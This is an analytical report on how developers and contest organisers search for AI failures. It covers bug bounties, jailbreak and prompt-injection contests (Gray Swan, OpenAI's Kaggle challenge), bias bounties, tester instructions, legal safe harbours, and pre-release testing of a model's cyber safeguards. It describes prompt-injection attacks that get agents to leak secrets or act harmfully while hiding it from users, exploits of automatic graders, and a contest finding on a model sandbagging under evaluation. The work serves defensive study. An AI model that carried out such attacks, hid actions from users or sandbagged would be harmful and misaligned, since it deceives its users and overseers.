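The figure of 7.24 rests on very few bugs. The published shares imply that hunters went from finding about one top-tier bug every three months to about three a month. When the starting number is that small, a few extra reports produce a huge percentage increase, which is why the interval is so wide. Even so, its lower end is above 2. For high-merit reports, the interval extends well below 1, so we can't be confident that they grew faster than the payments. The number of severe bugs clearly grew more slowly than the payments.

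Google had raised rewards most for its most important systems, and reports about those systems grew fastest. Reports of severe flaws in general grew much less. The money seems to have changed where people looked more than how serious their findings were. Hunters probably shifted some of that attention from other systems, because the share of bugs in the third of the four tiers fell by about half. The lowest tier's share did not fall, even though its rewards had stayed the same, so hunters weren't choosing where to look based only on rewards.

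### Veterans and newcomers

A larger reward can change how existing hunters work or bring in new ones, and Wang and colleagues found both effects. Veterans, who had submitted a report before the increase, accounted for much of the growth in top-tier and high-merit bugs. They may have been able to find such bugs earlier but not thought the reward worth the effort. Newcomers, who submitted their first report after the increase, accounted for a large part of the growth in the total number of bugs.

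However, the number of people joining each month hardly changed. Instead, a small group of the new arrivals found far more bugs in their first six months than earlier newcomers had. None of this group had moved over from another Google programme, although some may have come from other companies' bounties. The researchers suggest that some hunters are incidental, coming across a flaw while using a product and needing only enough money to make writing it up worthwhile, while others are professionals who earn part of their living from bounties and go where the pay is best. A higher reward would then have a strong effect on professionals but little effect on incidental hunters.

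If this is right, a developer should judge a reward by whether it attracts the few people likely to succeed, because counting participants would miss most of the reward's effect.

### How far to trust the Google result

Google did not assign rewards at random, so something else may have caused the increase. Wang and colleagues tested whether the number of bugs jumped at the moment of the change, rather than just averaging higher afterwards. They found a jump for top-tier bugs (p = 0.028). The jump in high-merit reports fell just short of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.067), and there was no clear jump in severe bugs or in the total. A hunter may take months to find a serious flaw, so a real effect could be too gradual for this test to detect. No type of bug increased significantly in the comparison programmes, which supports the reward as the cause.

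In October 2024, Google also launched a separate programme for its cloud products, which had supplied about 40% of the main programme's bugs. Publicity from the launch alone could have attracted hunters. With cloud bugs excluded, the total no longer rose, but the increases in top-tier and high-merit bugs remained. The finding about valuable bugs is therefore more convincing than the one about the total.

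One weakness of the elasticities is that they use what Google paid rather than what it offered. The average payment rises when hunters report better bugs, even if the price list stays the same. In the comparison programmes, it rose by 76% without any change in the posted rewards. The elasticity of 0.21 for all bugs therefore probably understates how strongly hunters responded to the new prices. The researchers also can't rule out changes in rival bounties, in what brokers pay for secret flaws, or in how many flaws Google's software contained. They don't know whether Google's own engineers would have found the same bugs.

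The numbers don't transfer directly to a jailbreak bounty. Google pays for every valid new bug, so higher rewards can bring in more of them. OpenAI's main prize for a universal jailbreak has only one winner, however many people search. Doubling it can affect how soon somebody wins, who takes part and how long they persist. Google's experience suggests that the last two effects are worth paying for if the reward is large enough to draw professionals from other work. Someone who could spend the same weeks pursuing Google's top tier of rewards may consider a prize small even if it is large compared with an average of $15 an hour.

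### The cost of reading the reports

Wang and colleagues say that most reports sent to Google lead to no confirmed bug, and that the vast majority of new hunters never find one. Someone still has to check every report, so a bounty takes reviewers' time as well as reward money.

AI tools have made this worse by reducing the time hunters spend on each report. If a person who values an hour at $30 can produce a plausible report in ten minutes, each report costs them $5. With a reward of $1,000, sending reports is profitable if more than one in 200 is valid, but reviewers still have to read them all.

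The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, tried several remedies. According to LWN, they made reporters declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. They banned offenders, who could open new accounts the next day. They also shamed offenders publicly, which helped a little. They ended the bounty in January 2026.

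Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* reports that submissions to Bugcrowd, a large bounty platform whose clients include OpenAI, more than quadrupled over three weeks in March. Most were false alarms or poor AI-generated findings. The software company Nextcloud paused its bounty in April for the same reason. Hale's (2026) *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* explains that GitHub split its programme into a public and a private one in July after receiving a flood of AI-written reports.

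In early October, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source programme, one of the two programmes Wang and colleagues had used for comparison. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, attributed the freeze to a surge of invalid AI-generated submissions that had overwhelmed reviewers. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, described the freeze as temporary and reported that Google had already complained in March about invented bugs and trivial findings.

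Valid reports can also overwhelm maintainers. The Internet Bug Bounty, which pools donations to pay for flaws in open-source software, paused in spring 2026 because people were finding flaws faster than volunteers could fix them. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* quotes HackerOne as saying that the balance between findings and the capacity to repair them had "substantively shifted". Node.js, which relied on this money, still accepts reports but no longer pays for them.

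At curl, the quality of reports improved after the payments ended. Stenberg, curl's creator, writes that invented reports have practically disappeared since spring 2026 and that the harder problem is now "high volume, high quality". In May, Willison (2026) quoted him as saying that reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, or more than one a day. Better reports don't always describe real vulnerabilities, though, and in one week in April curl received seven reports and confirmed one (Stenberg, 2026). Many of the others described ordinary bugs or unclear documentation.

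Ending the payments may have driven away people who sent in junk for money, which would also explain why Google still received junk in October, when it was still paying. But AI tools were improving over the same months, and that alone could have made the reports better. The volume at curl grew even without payment. When searching takes almost no effort, people will do it for recognition or out of curiosity, so a developer can't control the number of reports just by changing the payment.

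Jailbreak bounties are partly protected against this. The developer sets the questions in advance, so software can do much of the first check. In Anthropic's first bounty, HackerOne's reviewers used Claude to grade submissions, although hunters then learned to exploit the grader. Anthropic and OpenAI also restrict these programmes to people they have approved. Anthropic says it does this to respond to submissions quickly.

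The restriction may exclude some of the people a larger reward is meant to attract. Google's most productive newcomers had not come from any of its other programmes, so a company that invited only hunters it already knew would have missed them. Anthropic and OpenAI reduce this risk by taking applications, but they then have to judge talent from a form. For its first bounty, Anthropic received about 800 applications, had a Claude model score the answers for effort, skill and ethics, and admitted the highest scorers. It might therefore have rejected a gifted hunter who filled in the form carelessly.

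## What do competitions find?

Competitions reward entrants for outperforming one another, so what entrants look for depends on how the organisers score them. In an early example, visitors to the 2023 DEF CON hacking convention in Las Vegas attacked chatbots from several developers. A year later, Dziemian, in *Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship 2024*, advertised a $40,000 Gray Swan contest as a race to jailbreak as many models as possible, as quickly as possible. Organisers have since tried other scoring methods.

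### How scoring steers the search

Gray Swan (2025) recorded about 15 attempts per success against Meta's Llama 3.3 in its agent challenge, and about 68 against Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode. If every successful attack had earned a point, an entrant who only wanted points would have attacked Llama all month. Gray Swan prevented this by not scoring the same success twice, so the easy points ran out. Entrants made about 119,000 attempts on the ordinary version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and only 76,000 on Llama. But the same rule meant that entrants earned no points for finding a second, quite different way to break the same model on the same behaviour.

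The contest in *The Attacker Moves Second* rewarded short prompts. More than 500 people took part, and each successful attack scored 5,000 points minus the number of tokens it used (tokens are the word fragments that models read). The shortest prompt on each challenge won $200, and the seven highest scorers also won between $250 and $8,000. The scoring rule excludes some attacks that would do well elsewhere. Gray Swan interviewed an entrant in one of its contests who had succeeded with a 4,225-word prompt and found long prompts much easier to get working. In this contest, that prompt would probably have used more than 5,000 tokens and scored below zero.

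The organisers penalised length to encourage innovation, but the easiest way to gain more points was to cut words from a prompt that already worked. Entrants made 265 successful attacks on one defence and 178 on another, and some of these may be shortened versions of the same prompt.

Trimming might also help explain why submissions succeeded more often against Gemini 2.5 Flash when a detector called PromptGuard screened what the model read (23.8%) than when it had no added defence (9.3%). Probably, different people attacked the two versions, or people who had beaten the detector kept sending in shorter prompts. The detector is unlikely to have made the model easier to hijack.

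Microsoft tried to steer entrants towards harder targets in a $10,000 prompt injection contest, described in its *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025). Teams earned bonus points for being among the first to solve a level and for solving levels that few other teams solved. The second bonus gave teams a reason to attempt levels where others had failed, but it rewarded difficulty rather than novelty, so a team could earn it with a familiar technique.

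### Gray Swan's agent contests

Zou, Lin and colleagues analysed the 2025 challenge in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Entrants attacked agents in simulated roles, such as medical clerk or shopping assistant, and tried to make them leak secrets, pursue harmful goals, produce forbidden content or take forbidden actions. They could ask the agent directly or hide instructions in material it read. The later contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed allowed only hidden instructions, and in most of its scenarios entrants also had to get the agent to carry out the harmful action without revealing it to the user.

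| | Agent challenge, spring 2025 | Prompt-injection contest, results published March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Target behaviours | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | About 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt, from the most to the least robust model | 1.5% to 6.5% | 0.5% to 8.5% |
| Prize pool | $171,800 | $40,000 |
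| Prize money per success | About $2.80 | About $4.60 |

In the 2025 challenge, entrants broke every model on every behaviour. The later contest separated the models more clearly. Entrants succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios in the final analysis, but against Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13. They also made fewer attempts against Opus, about 12,000 compared with 19,600 against Gemini. At Opus's success rate of 0.5%, another 7,600 attempts would have produced about 38 more successes, perhaps some in new scenarios, but the gap between the two models would still have been large.

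Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others. Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, puts the share that carried over at between 15% and 50%. The share depends heavily on which model an attack originally beat. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on 15 models. Those that had originally beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other contest models, while none of those from Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. Only 44 of the 2,679 attacks had originally beaten Opus. Most attacks a contest collects therefore come from weaker models, and the developer of a strong model learns little from them.

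The collected attacks can still be useful after the contest. Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 of them and tried them on 19 models, including two that had not taken part. With ten attacks per behaviour, most of the models failed on nearly every behaviour.

An attack that succeeds in a contest doesn't always succeed again. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks on the same models they had originally worked against, many failed. Reruns did comparatively well against the robust Claude and GPT models, but even there the success rate was only somewhere above 50%. The contest had tested each attack once, so some of the 8,648 successes were partly luck. In another contest, Gray Swan required each attack to succeed in all of several test cases, and about 7% of submissions passed.

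Gray Swan ran rounds of the prompt-injection contest in April, June, July and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. In October it launched a larger one called IPI Black. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection sponsored its $300,000 in prizes.

### People against automated search

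*The Attacker Moves Second* also reports an automated search on 29 of the scenarios that people had attacked. The search could query the target up to 800 times per scenario, and it succeeded on 69% of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded on every scenario.

Individuals did less well than the crowd. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the automated search. The crowd's advantage therefore came largely from its size and variety. A developer who hired one good tester at random from this contest might have learned less than from running the automated search.

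The comparison also favours the crowd, because the software ran once on each scenario while up to several hundred people tried it independently. The researchers expect that more runs would have helped the software considerably. It also used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write its attacks, and a newer model would probably do better.

### What automatic judges accept

Large contests need software to judge submissions. In the 2025 challenge, Gray Swan used programs that checked the agent's actions, three language models that voted on the transcript, or both. Entrants found gaps in these checks. One task was to make an agent speak French against its instructions. One entrant got it to repeat "week-end" a hundred times, and the judge accepted this as French. Another task was to make an agent knowingly sell insulin above the legal price, and some entrants passed even though the agent believed the price was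 legal.

Zou and colleagues found these cases by reading some of the submissions, and they used a stricter judge to choose attacks for their later tests. The appeals process could not have caught such mistakes, because entrants will appeal when the judge rejects a real success but have no reason to report an undeserved point. The total of 62,000 is therefore probably somewhat too high.

Automatic judging also affects which failures the organisers ask for. In 39 of the later contest's 41 scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken a particular action, such as sending a file or approving a booking. This kind of scoring is fast and fairly consistent, but it works badly for failures that take judgement to recognise, such as a poor answer to a user in distress.

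### What OpenAI got by paying for novelty

OpenAI's 2025 Kaggle contest instead rewarded "novel" vulnerabilities, meaning ones that nobody had identified before (Weedon, 2025, *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*). Its target was gpt-oss-20b, a model that anyone can download, and it split a $500,000 pool equally among ten winners. According to a listing for the event, *Red‑Teaming Challenge*, teams could submit up to five distinct issues, with a report on each.

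The successful entries covered more subjects than a list of forbidden actions would have allowed. In *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge*, ndurner describes receiving an honourable mention for work on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, in this case when it appears to be under evaluation. In *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, ndurner names as a favourite a prize-winning project on how the model decides whose instructions take priority. Holistic AI, which sells AI governance software and was among the ten winners, emphasised the systems of agents that people build on top of a model. MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) describes a top-20 entry that examined safeguards that rely on the model's own reasoning.

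These are mostly entrants' accounts of their own work, so they are not a representative sample, but they show what the rules made possible. A contest that pays per break could reward the finding on sandbagging only if the organisers had anticipated sandbagging and written a test for it.

OpenAI paid far more per winning entry than Gray Swan paid per success. An expert also had to read each report and know the field well enough to recognise a new finding. The rules discouraged many people from finishing. MCML counts more than 5,900 participants but only about 600 ranked entries, although some entries came from teams. Ten of those entries won, or less than 2%, whereas 161 of the almost 2,000 people in Gray Swan's 2025 challenge won something, or about 8%.

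The scoring rule may not be the only reason for the variety. Entrants could run gpt-oss-20b on their own computers and experiment on it as much as they liked, while Gray Swan's entrants had to work through a web page. A fair test would give entrants the same model and access under both rules.

A later DEF CON contest also had a panel of experts evaluate the flaws that entrants reported, according to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge*. Entrants could use a web page or a testing framework from the UK institute, and the winner considered the framework's automation a great advantage.

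### How many different failures lie behind the counts?

What competitions find depends on which successes we count as the same failure. The coarsest method is to count combinations of model and behaviour. The 2025 challenge had at most 968 of these (22 models times 44 behaviours), so the 62,000 successes amount to about 64 per combination. The five leading entrants each scored exactly 924, which equals 44 behaviours on 21 models and was probably the maximum possible score. If so, each of the five alone found nearly every combination that almost 2,000 entrants found together.

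Counting combinations doesn't show how people succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues tried to count techniques in the later contest. They used a language model to label the entrants' submissions, sorted the labels into nearly 1,000 groups, and then condensed these into 27 strategies using another model and a manual check. The contest could therefore be said to have explored about 1,000 techniques or 27, depending on how finely one divides them. The average attempt combined about four of the 27 strategies, so the number of possible mixtures is much larger.

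They also found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios, containing 117 attacks in all. The largest group had 63 attacks, which between them worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. In the 2025 challenge, one template that needed only a change of task succeeded on 58% of behaviours with Gemini 1.5 Flash and on 33% with Llama 3.3. If entrants reuse such a template, a single discovery can add dozens of successes to the total.

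For a developer, the most useful definition may be that two attacks exploit the same failure if one repair stops both. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment that comes closer to measuring this, although it used automated tools rather than a contest. Two tools attacked the same small model, producing 7,132 and 4,282 working attacks. The researchers retrained the model on each collection, then tested it on 40 tasks with three kinds of attack that it hadn't seen.

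The larger collection gave worse protection. In the worst case, attackers hijacked the model trained on it in 19 of the 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the model trained on the smaller collection. A gap of eight tasks could be chance, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups. The researchers think the tools kept rewording a few attacks that worked. Both tools had checks meant to force variety, but these measured differences in wording, and one tool could pass its check by changing capital letters.

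The researchers then built a system that gave the attacking tool an extra reward for each working attack that used a new technique. Models trained with this system resisted more than 99.5% of standard attacks, although persistent attackers still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. The system also changed how the model learned to defend itself, so the reward for variety may explain only part of the improvement. Contest organisers could do the same by paying extra for the first success with each technique. They would need a judge that can tell a new technique from a reworded old one, which the tools' own checks failed to do.

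### A few people find most of it

In the later Gray Swan contest, the 50 most active of the 464 participants accounted for about 88% of the attempts and a similar share of the successes, averaging about 4,800 attempts and 150 successes each. The other 414 averaged about 80 attempts and between two and three successes. If the same 50 people led on both measures, they succeeded about as often per attempt as everyone else and had more successes mainly because they made more attempts.

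Besides persistence, what a contest finds can depend on who enters. Of the five groups of attacks that worked widely, four each came from a single participant. Without those four people, the contest might have missed the attacks that worked in the most scenarios.

The 2025 challenge looks less concentrated. Its top ten competitors scored 8,955 successes, about 14% of the total, but the rule against repeated points limited how much they could add, so this figure probably understates their share of the work. The ten leaders took about 31% of the prize money. The person in fourth place earned more than the winner, $9,262 compared with $7,332, and the most of anyone, because Gray Swan also gave prizes for other achievements, such as being the first to break a particular combination.

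A contest's result depends on whether its few best attackers take part. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work, because attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. Gray Swan's online community has stayed at about 15,000 people, but Fredrikson said keeping them engaged had taken a lot of effort. A falling success rate over several contests could therefore mean that models have improved or that the best attackers have lost interest.

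Open entry helps find such people. According to Fredrikson, the best performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. A company choosing testers by their technical qualifications might well have turned the lawyer away.

### What contests leave out

Contest conditions can be easier or harder than those a real attacker faces. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, entrants could see the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. Real attackers would often have to guess both. Gray Swan also asked developers to switch off any additional filters and ran most models without their reasoning modes. But entrants had only one chance to influence the agent in each conversation, so they couldn't adapt to its response or build up an attack gradually. The researchers treat their success rates as an upper bound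 for single-step attacks like these, and the rates provide little evidence about longer attacks.

CAISI values contests because people adapt their attacks to the target, which a fixed set of known attacks cannot do. But the simulated settings limit what people can discover. In a mock inbox with one place to insert text, nobody will find a flaw in the real email program or in the way two products share a login. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent, by contrast, depended on software flaws in the actual product. IPI Black partly closes this gap because it uses the software that runs agents in commercial products.

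Public contests are also a poor place to test models without safeguards. Fredrikson said that every model on the public platform has its guardrails on, and that Gray Swan sometimes tests unguarded models in private contests, where it vets participants and requires them to sign non-disclosure agreements.

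## How do scope and instructions limit what can be found?

Before a search begins, the organiser has to decide which failures count and how to describe them to the testers. Even skilled testers with plenty of time may never look for a failure that their instructions don't mention or that the programme won't pay for.

### A simulation of different instructions

Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 examples, made up of 38 exercises in which people attacked a model and 190 automated methods. They found that the instructions varied in thirteen ways, including length, the expertise required, how narrowly they named the harm and whether they defined it. One exercise asked people to "make the AI behave badly", while others named a single area of risk and listed its subcategories. Some instructions were one line long and others ran to more than 500 words. Testers looking for the same kind of harm in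 the same system could therefore receive almost entirely different instructions.

To see how much this matters, the researchers took real instructions from Anthropic, Meta, Gray Swan, AISI and KAIST, a Korean university. A language model rewrote each text once for each combination of three harms (physical harm, psychological harm and loss of autonomy) and three levels of precision, producing 45 sets of instructions. A small open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 attacks from each set, refined them automatically and tried them on five open models. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 gave valid results. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored each answer from 1 to 10, and an attack counted as successful if the answer scored 6 or more.

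| Feature of the instructions | Success rate | Assigned or observed? |
|---|---|---|
| Precision about the harm | Broad 18.3%, intermediate 16.1%, specific 17.3% | Assigned |
| Worked examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% | Observed |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% | Observed |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% | Observed |

The researchers chose the harm and the level of precision for each set, so those comparisons are experimental. They measured length only after the rewriting, and the examples and definitions came from the original texts. Only Anthropic's and AISI's texts contained examples, so the gap between 21.7% and 14.4% is a difference between two organisations' instructions and those of three others. Among those three, Gray Swan's instructions were for professionals breaking into a computer network, and they may have been poorly suited to testing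 chatbots for reasons unrelated to examples.

In a repeat of the experiment, a proprietary frontier model rewrote the instructions and produced the attacks. Neither examples (p = 0.083) nor definitions (p = 0.182) had a statistically significant effect in the main test. Both effects became significant when the researchers did not account for other differences between the five source texts, but those differences are the reason to doubt that result.

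The U-shaped effect of instruction length is also uncertain. Feffer and colleagues suggest that short instructions let the attacker use its existing knowledge and long ones give it useful material, while medium ones restrict it without helping much. But length had no significant effect when they tested a frontier model as the target.

The result for precision has a different weakness, because the harm changed along with the level of detail. For loss of autonomy, the broad instructions concerned people's control over their own decisions, the intermediate ones concerned intellectual property, and the specific ones asked for a long passage from a particular novel. A broad instruction also lets the attacker choose an easier and less serious target. On GLM-5.2, the largest of the open models, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time under broad instructions about physical harm but only about 5% under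 the two narrower versions, which concerned loss of life. An organiser looking for the gravest failures would learn little from the higher figure.

### Does the choice of harm matter as much as the choice of model?

Feffer and colleagues also estimated how much results vary between kinds of harm and between target models. A typical shift in the kind of harm changed the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by a factor of about 1.24, and a typical shift in the target model changed them by about 1.31. If the success rate started at 17%, the first shift would raise it to about 20% and the second to about 21%. The researchers conclude that what an exercise focuses on matters nearly as much as which model it tests.

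That conclusion depends heavily on which models they compared. All five targets came from the Mistral and GLM families, and attacks succeeded at fairly similar rates against them. When the researchers added the proprietary frontier model, which resisted far more of the attacks, the factor for variation between targets rose from 1.31 to about 5.7. They give no new figure for the kind of harm, but the near-tie between the two factors almost certainly disappeared. The original estimate for the kind of harm, 1.24, is also rough because it rests on only three kinds.

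### Why simulated testers are weak evidence about people

Language models can react strongly to details of wording and layout that a person would ignore. A person can also ask the organiser what an instruction means, or decide to report something outside it. The target models in the simulation saw only the attacks, not the instructions, so definitions of harm may have lowered the success rate partly by making the attacking model more reluctant. A definition of "self-harm" is unlikely to make a paid expert refuse the job.

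The simulated attacker was also offered no prize or hourly fee, and the researchers held its expertise fixed. In a real contest, the scoring rules could easily matter more than the wording of the instructions. Feffer and colleagues say that simulations are no substitute for research with human participants and hope that theirs will encourage such studies.

One of their conclusions doesn't depend on the simulation, though. An exercise can't show that a model is free of a harm that nobody told the testers to look for.

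### What developers pay for and what they exclude

Bounties set these limits in writing. The public safety bounty that OpenAI opened in March 2026 covers hijacked agents, leaks of the company's proprietary information and ways around account restrictions. It excludes rude language and information that is easy to find with a search engine. OpenAI may pay case by case for other flaws that lead directly to user harm, if there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A faulty permission setting meets that condition more easily than a tendency to give worse advice to some groups of people, which may have no single cause to repair.

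Google sets similar limits. Its published rules (Google, 2023) excluded harmful answers already available online and problems the company already knew about. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google launched a dedicated AI bounty in October 2025. The program pays for attacks that change a victim's account or leak sensitive data, but excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues as such. Google says a bounty isn't "the right format" for content problems and asks people to report them through the products themselves, without a reward.

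Anthropic's programmes cover a smaller area in more depth. Its 2025 bounty tested classifiers that "focus narrowly on specific harms", namely chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. The bounty would not have paid a participant for discovering that the same model gave biased career advice.

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) found 96 other AI vendors that gave outsiders no way to report a flaw, not even an email address for security reports. Another seven explicitly refused reports about AI. Tripadvisor declared attacks on its AI systems ineligible, while the bank Nubank described its exclusion of language-model applications as temporary.

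### Bounties for bias

A few organisations have paid people to look for the failures that these programmes exclude. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) found five programmes that reward outsiders for reporting bias, all run by American organisations. The four public ones offered about $77,000 in prizes between 2021 and 2024, while Anthropic paid out $95,000 in its first jailbreak bounty alone.

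The US Department of Defense ran one of the five in 2024, with $24,000 in prizes for finding discriminatory answers from a language model. The winner, security professional Keith Hoodlet, found that the model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that superior officers were men. People who usually look for security flaws can evidently find bias too, when they are asked to look for it.

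In 2021, Twitter held the first bias bounty, on the tool that cropped images in users' posts. Participants had a week, and five winners shared $7,000. The organisers reported that entrants found kinds of bias beyond race and gender. But the scoring gave more points to harms that affected more people. The Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against harmful AI, objected that this discouraged people from looking for harms to small groups such as trans people.

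A proposed payment scheme that Kucenko and colleagues describe could have the same effect. It would base the reward on the size of the group that a model serves badly and on how much the hunter's correction improves the results for that group. If the payment were the two multiplied together, correcting an error rate that is 20 percentage points too high for 1% of users would earn a fifth as much as correcting one that is 2 points too high for half of them. Hunters would therefore have a financial reason to neglect the small group, even though its problem is ten times as severe.

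A programme called a bias bounty may not involve searching a finished product for bias. The nonprofit Bias Buccaneers asked entrants to build a model that labels faces by skin tone, perceived gender and age. One challenge from Humane Intelligence, another nonprofit, involved choosing sites for planting trees. When Kucenko and colleagues did their search in November 2024, Twitter was the only company to have held a bias bounty on its own AI tool.

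The people most exposed to a bias may be less likely to take part in contests to find it. Most contest winners had quantitative backgrounds, often in AI, although most of the contests were open to everyone. In a workshop on bias bounties, queer participants worried that reporting a harm could reveal their identity. Contests that require less technical work might draw more people. Penn State's *Competition helps expose demographic and cultural biases in generative AI tools* describes a four-day event that asked the university's students and faculty to find prompts that exposed demographic and cultural biases.

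### Distressed users and less-used languages

There is much less evidence about harm to distressed users. In the simulation by Feffer and colleagues, attacks aimed at psychological harm succeeded about 20% of the time, compared with 13% for physical harm, which had the lowest rate on every open model. This fits AISI's experience that testers needed hours to break one model's biology safeguards but minutes for other harms. However, these attacks were designed to draw out harmful content, and a distressed user isn't trying to break anything, so the figures are weak evidence of how a model behaves when an ordinary conversation goes wrong.

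Failures in less-used languages are even harder to find through a general bounty, because testers have to know the language and often the culture. For one of the five exercises behind the simulation, KAIST asked participants in Korea to look for prejudice about *jibangdae*, the country's provincial universities. It recruited people with personal experience of such stereotypes and paid them $38 each. Few hunters in an English-language programme would have thought of the subject. None of the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic programmes described above lists worse answers in a particular language among the failures it pays for.

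### Legal protection for uninvited testers

Universities, journalists and campaigners could look for failures that developers don't pay people to find, but they may risk losing their accounts or being sued. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* summarises a 2024 study of seven leading developers, none of which offered comprehensive protection to outside researchers. According to Stanford HAI, conventional security researchers are better protected because they have established rules for disclosing flaws, promises from companies and safeguards from the US Department of Justice.

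The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposes a safe harbour, a promise by companies not to punish research done in good faith, even if it exposes them to criticism. Researchers would have to protect privacy and avoid harming users or disrupting the business. The commitments are voluntary, so a developer that fears embarrassment can decline to make them.

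US law gives some protection to people who test models without an invitation. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the US Copyright Office clarified that neither using jailbreak prompts nor opening a new account after a ban by itself violates the federal prohibition on circumventing access controls to software. But the office refused to create an exemption for AI research, and other anti-hacking laws may still apply. The existing protections mostly cover security research, so they may not cover someone testing for discrimination or toxic language. The failures that bounties tend to exclude are therefore often legally riskier to investigate without an invitation.

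HackerOne introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026). It gives companies ready-made terms for authorising good-faith tests. It presumably helps only where a company adopts it, and it doesn't pay for anyone's time.

### Is a narrow scope a sensible use of effort?

Developers can reply that skilled testers are scarce and should work on the gravest harms. Anthropic makes this case in HackerOne's *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which describes universal jailbreaks as some of the most significant vulnerabilities in high-risk areas. Answers to a fixed list of questions are also easier to judge than bias, which reviewers may disagree about. Kucenko and colleagues point out that a definition of bias must be clear enough to apply but not so strict that it excludes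 real cases. Paying for any harmful answer would also attract more reports than reviewers could handle, as has happened with some software bounties.

This is a good argument for restricting the largest prizes, but it doesn't justify not searching for the other harms. Google's alternative, reporting through the product, works when a user can recognise an answer as bad, but it works poorly for bias that appears only when somebody compares many answers. A woman who gets a cautious salary suggestion from a chatbot can't see what it would have told a man with the same CV. Someone in acute distress is also unlikely to fill in a form.

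The reply also depends on developers already knowing how common the excluded failures are. If ten million people in distress use a product over a year, mishandling one conversation in a thousand fails 10,000 of them, while mishandling one in a million fails ten. A developer has to search for these failures to learn which rate is closer to the truth, and a modest search might be enough to rule out the higher one.

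A developer could also run such a search without a bounty, by setting aside some of its paid testers' hours for a broader brief or by hiring people who speak a particular language or know a particular community. This would leave fewer hours for weapons and cyberattacks, but the first hours spent on a neglected harm may well teach the developer more than the last of several thousand spent on biology.

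## When different testers attack the same model, do they find different failures?

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, is a good case for comparing testers who worked on different terms. Over a few weeks, a government institute, bounty hunters, contractors, an automated attacker, academics, one of Anthropic's investors and a well-known jailbreaker tried to break it or a close substitute. Their results differed a lot, but so did their access, methods and definitions of success.

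Fable 5 is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small group of trusted partners could use. Anthropic added safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology so that it could offer Fable 5 to everyone. In cybersecurity, a detector monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which helps decide whether to block it. If it is blocked, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead on most of Anthropic's products.

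### What testers reported before release

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes tests of the model's cybersecurity safeguards in which most testers worked from a set of realistic tasks, such as creating ransomware or exploiting a vulnerability. Anthropic chose tasks that two of its older models could usually complete, so that failure to complete one would point to the safeguards rather than to a lack of ability. A jailbreak counted as universal if it unblocked most or all cyber tasks, and as task-specific if it unblocked only one.

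| Tester | Terms | Target and access | Effort | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Government staff | Fable 5 with its launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single harmful questions, then some multi-step tasks, but no reliable completion of long ones |
| Public bounty, run with Gray Swan | Rewards for jailbreaks | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, through a web platform | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two task-specific jailbreaks, none universal |
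| Private bounty, run with Gray Swan | Rewards, later hourly pay | Fable 5, through the same platform | 2,000 submissions | None |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | In-house | Fable 5, with the ability to undo a blocked step | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of short tasks, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |
| Trajectory Labs | Outside firm | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one approach, about five more on another | A working exploit for a Firefox vulnerability and jailbreaks on several simpler tasks, none universal |
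| 10a Labs | Outside firm | Probably the same version of Opus 4.8 | About 20 hours on one ransomware task | None |
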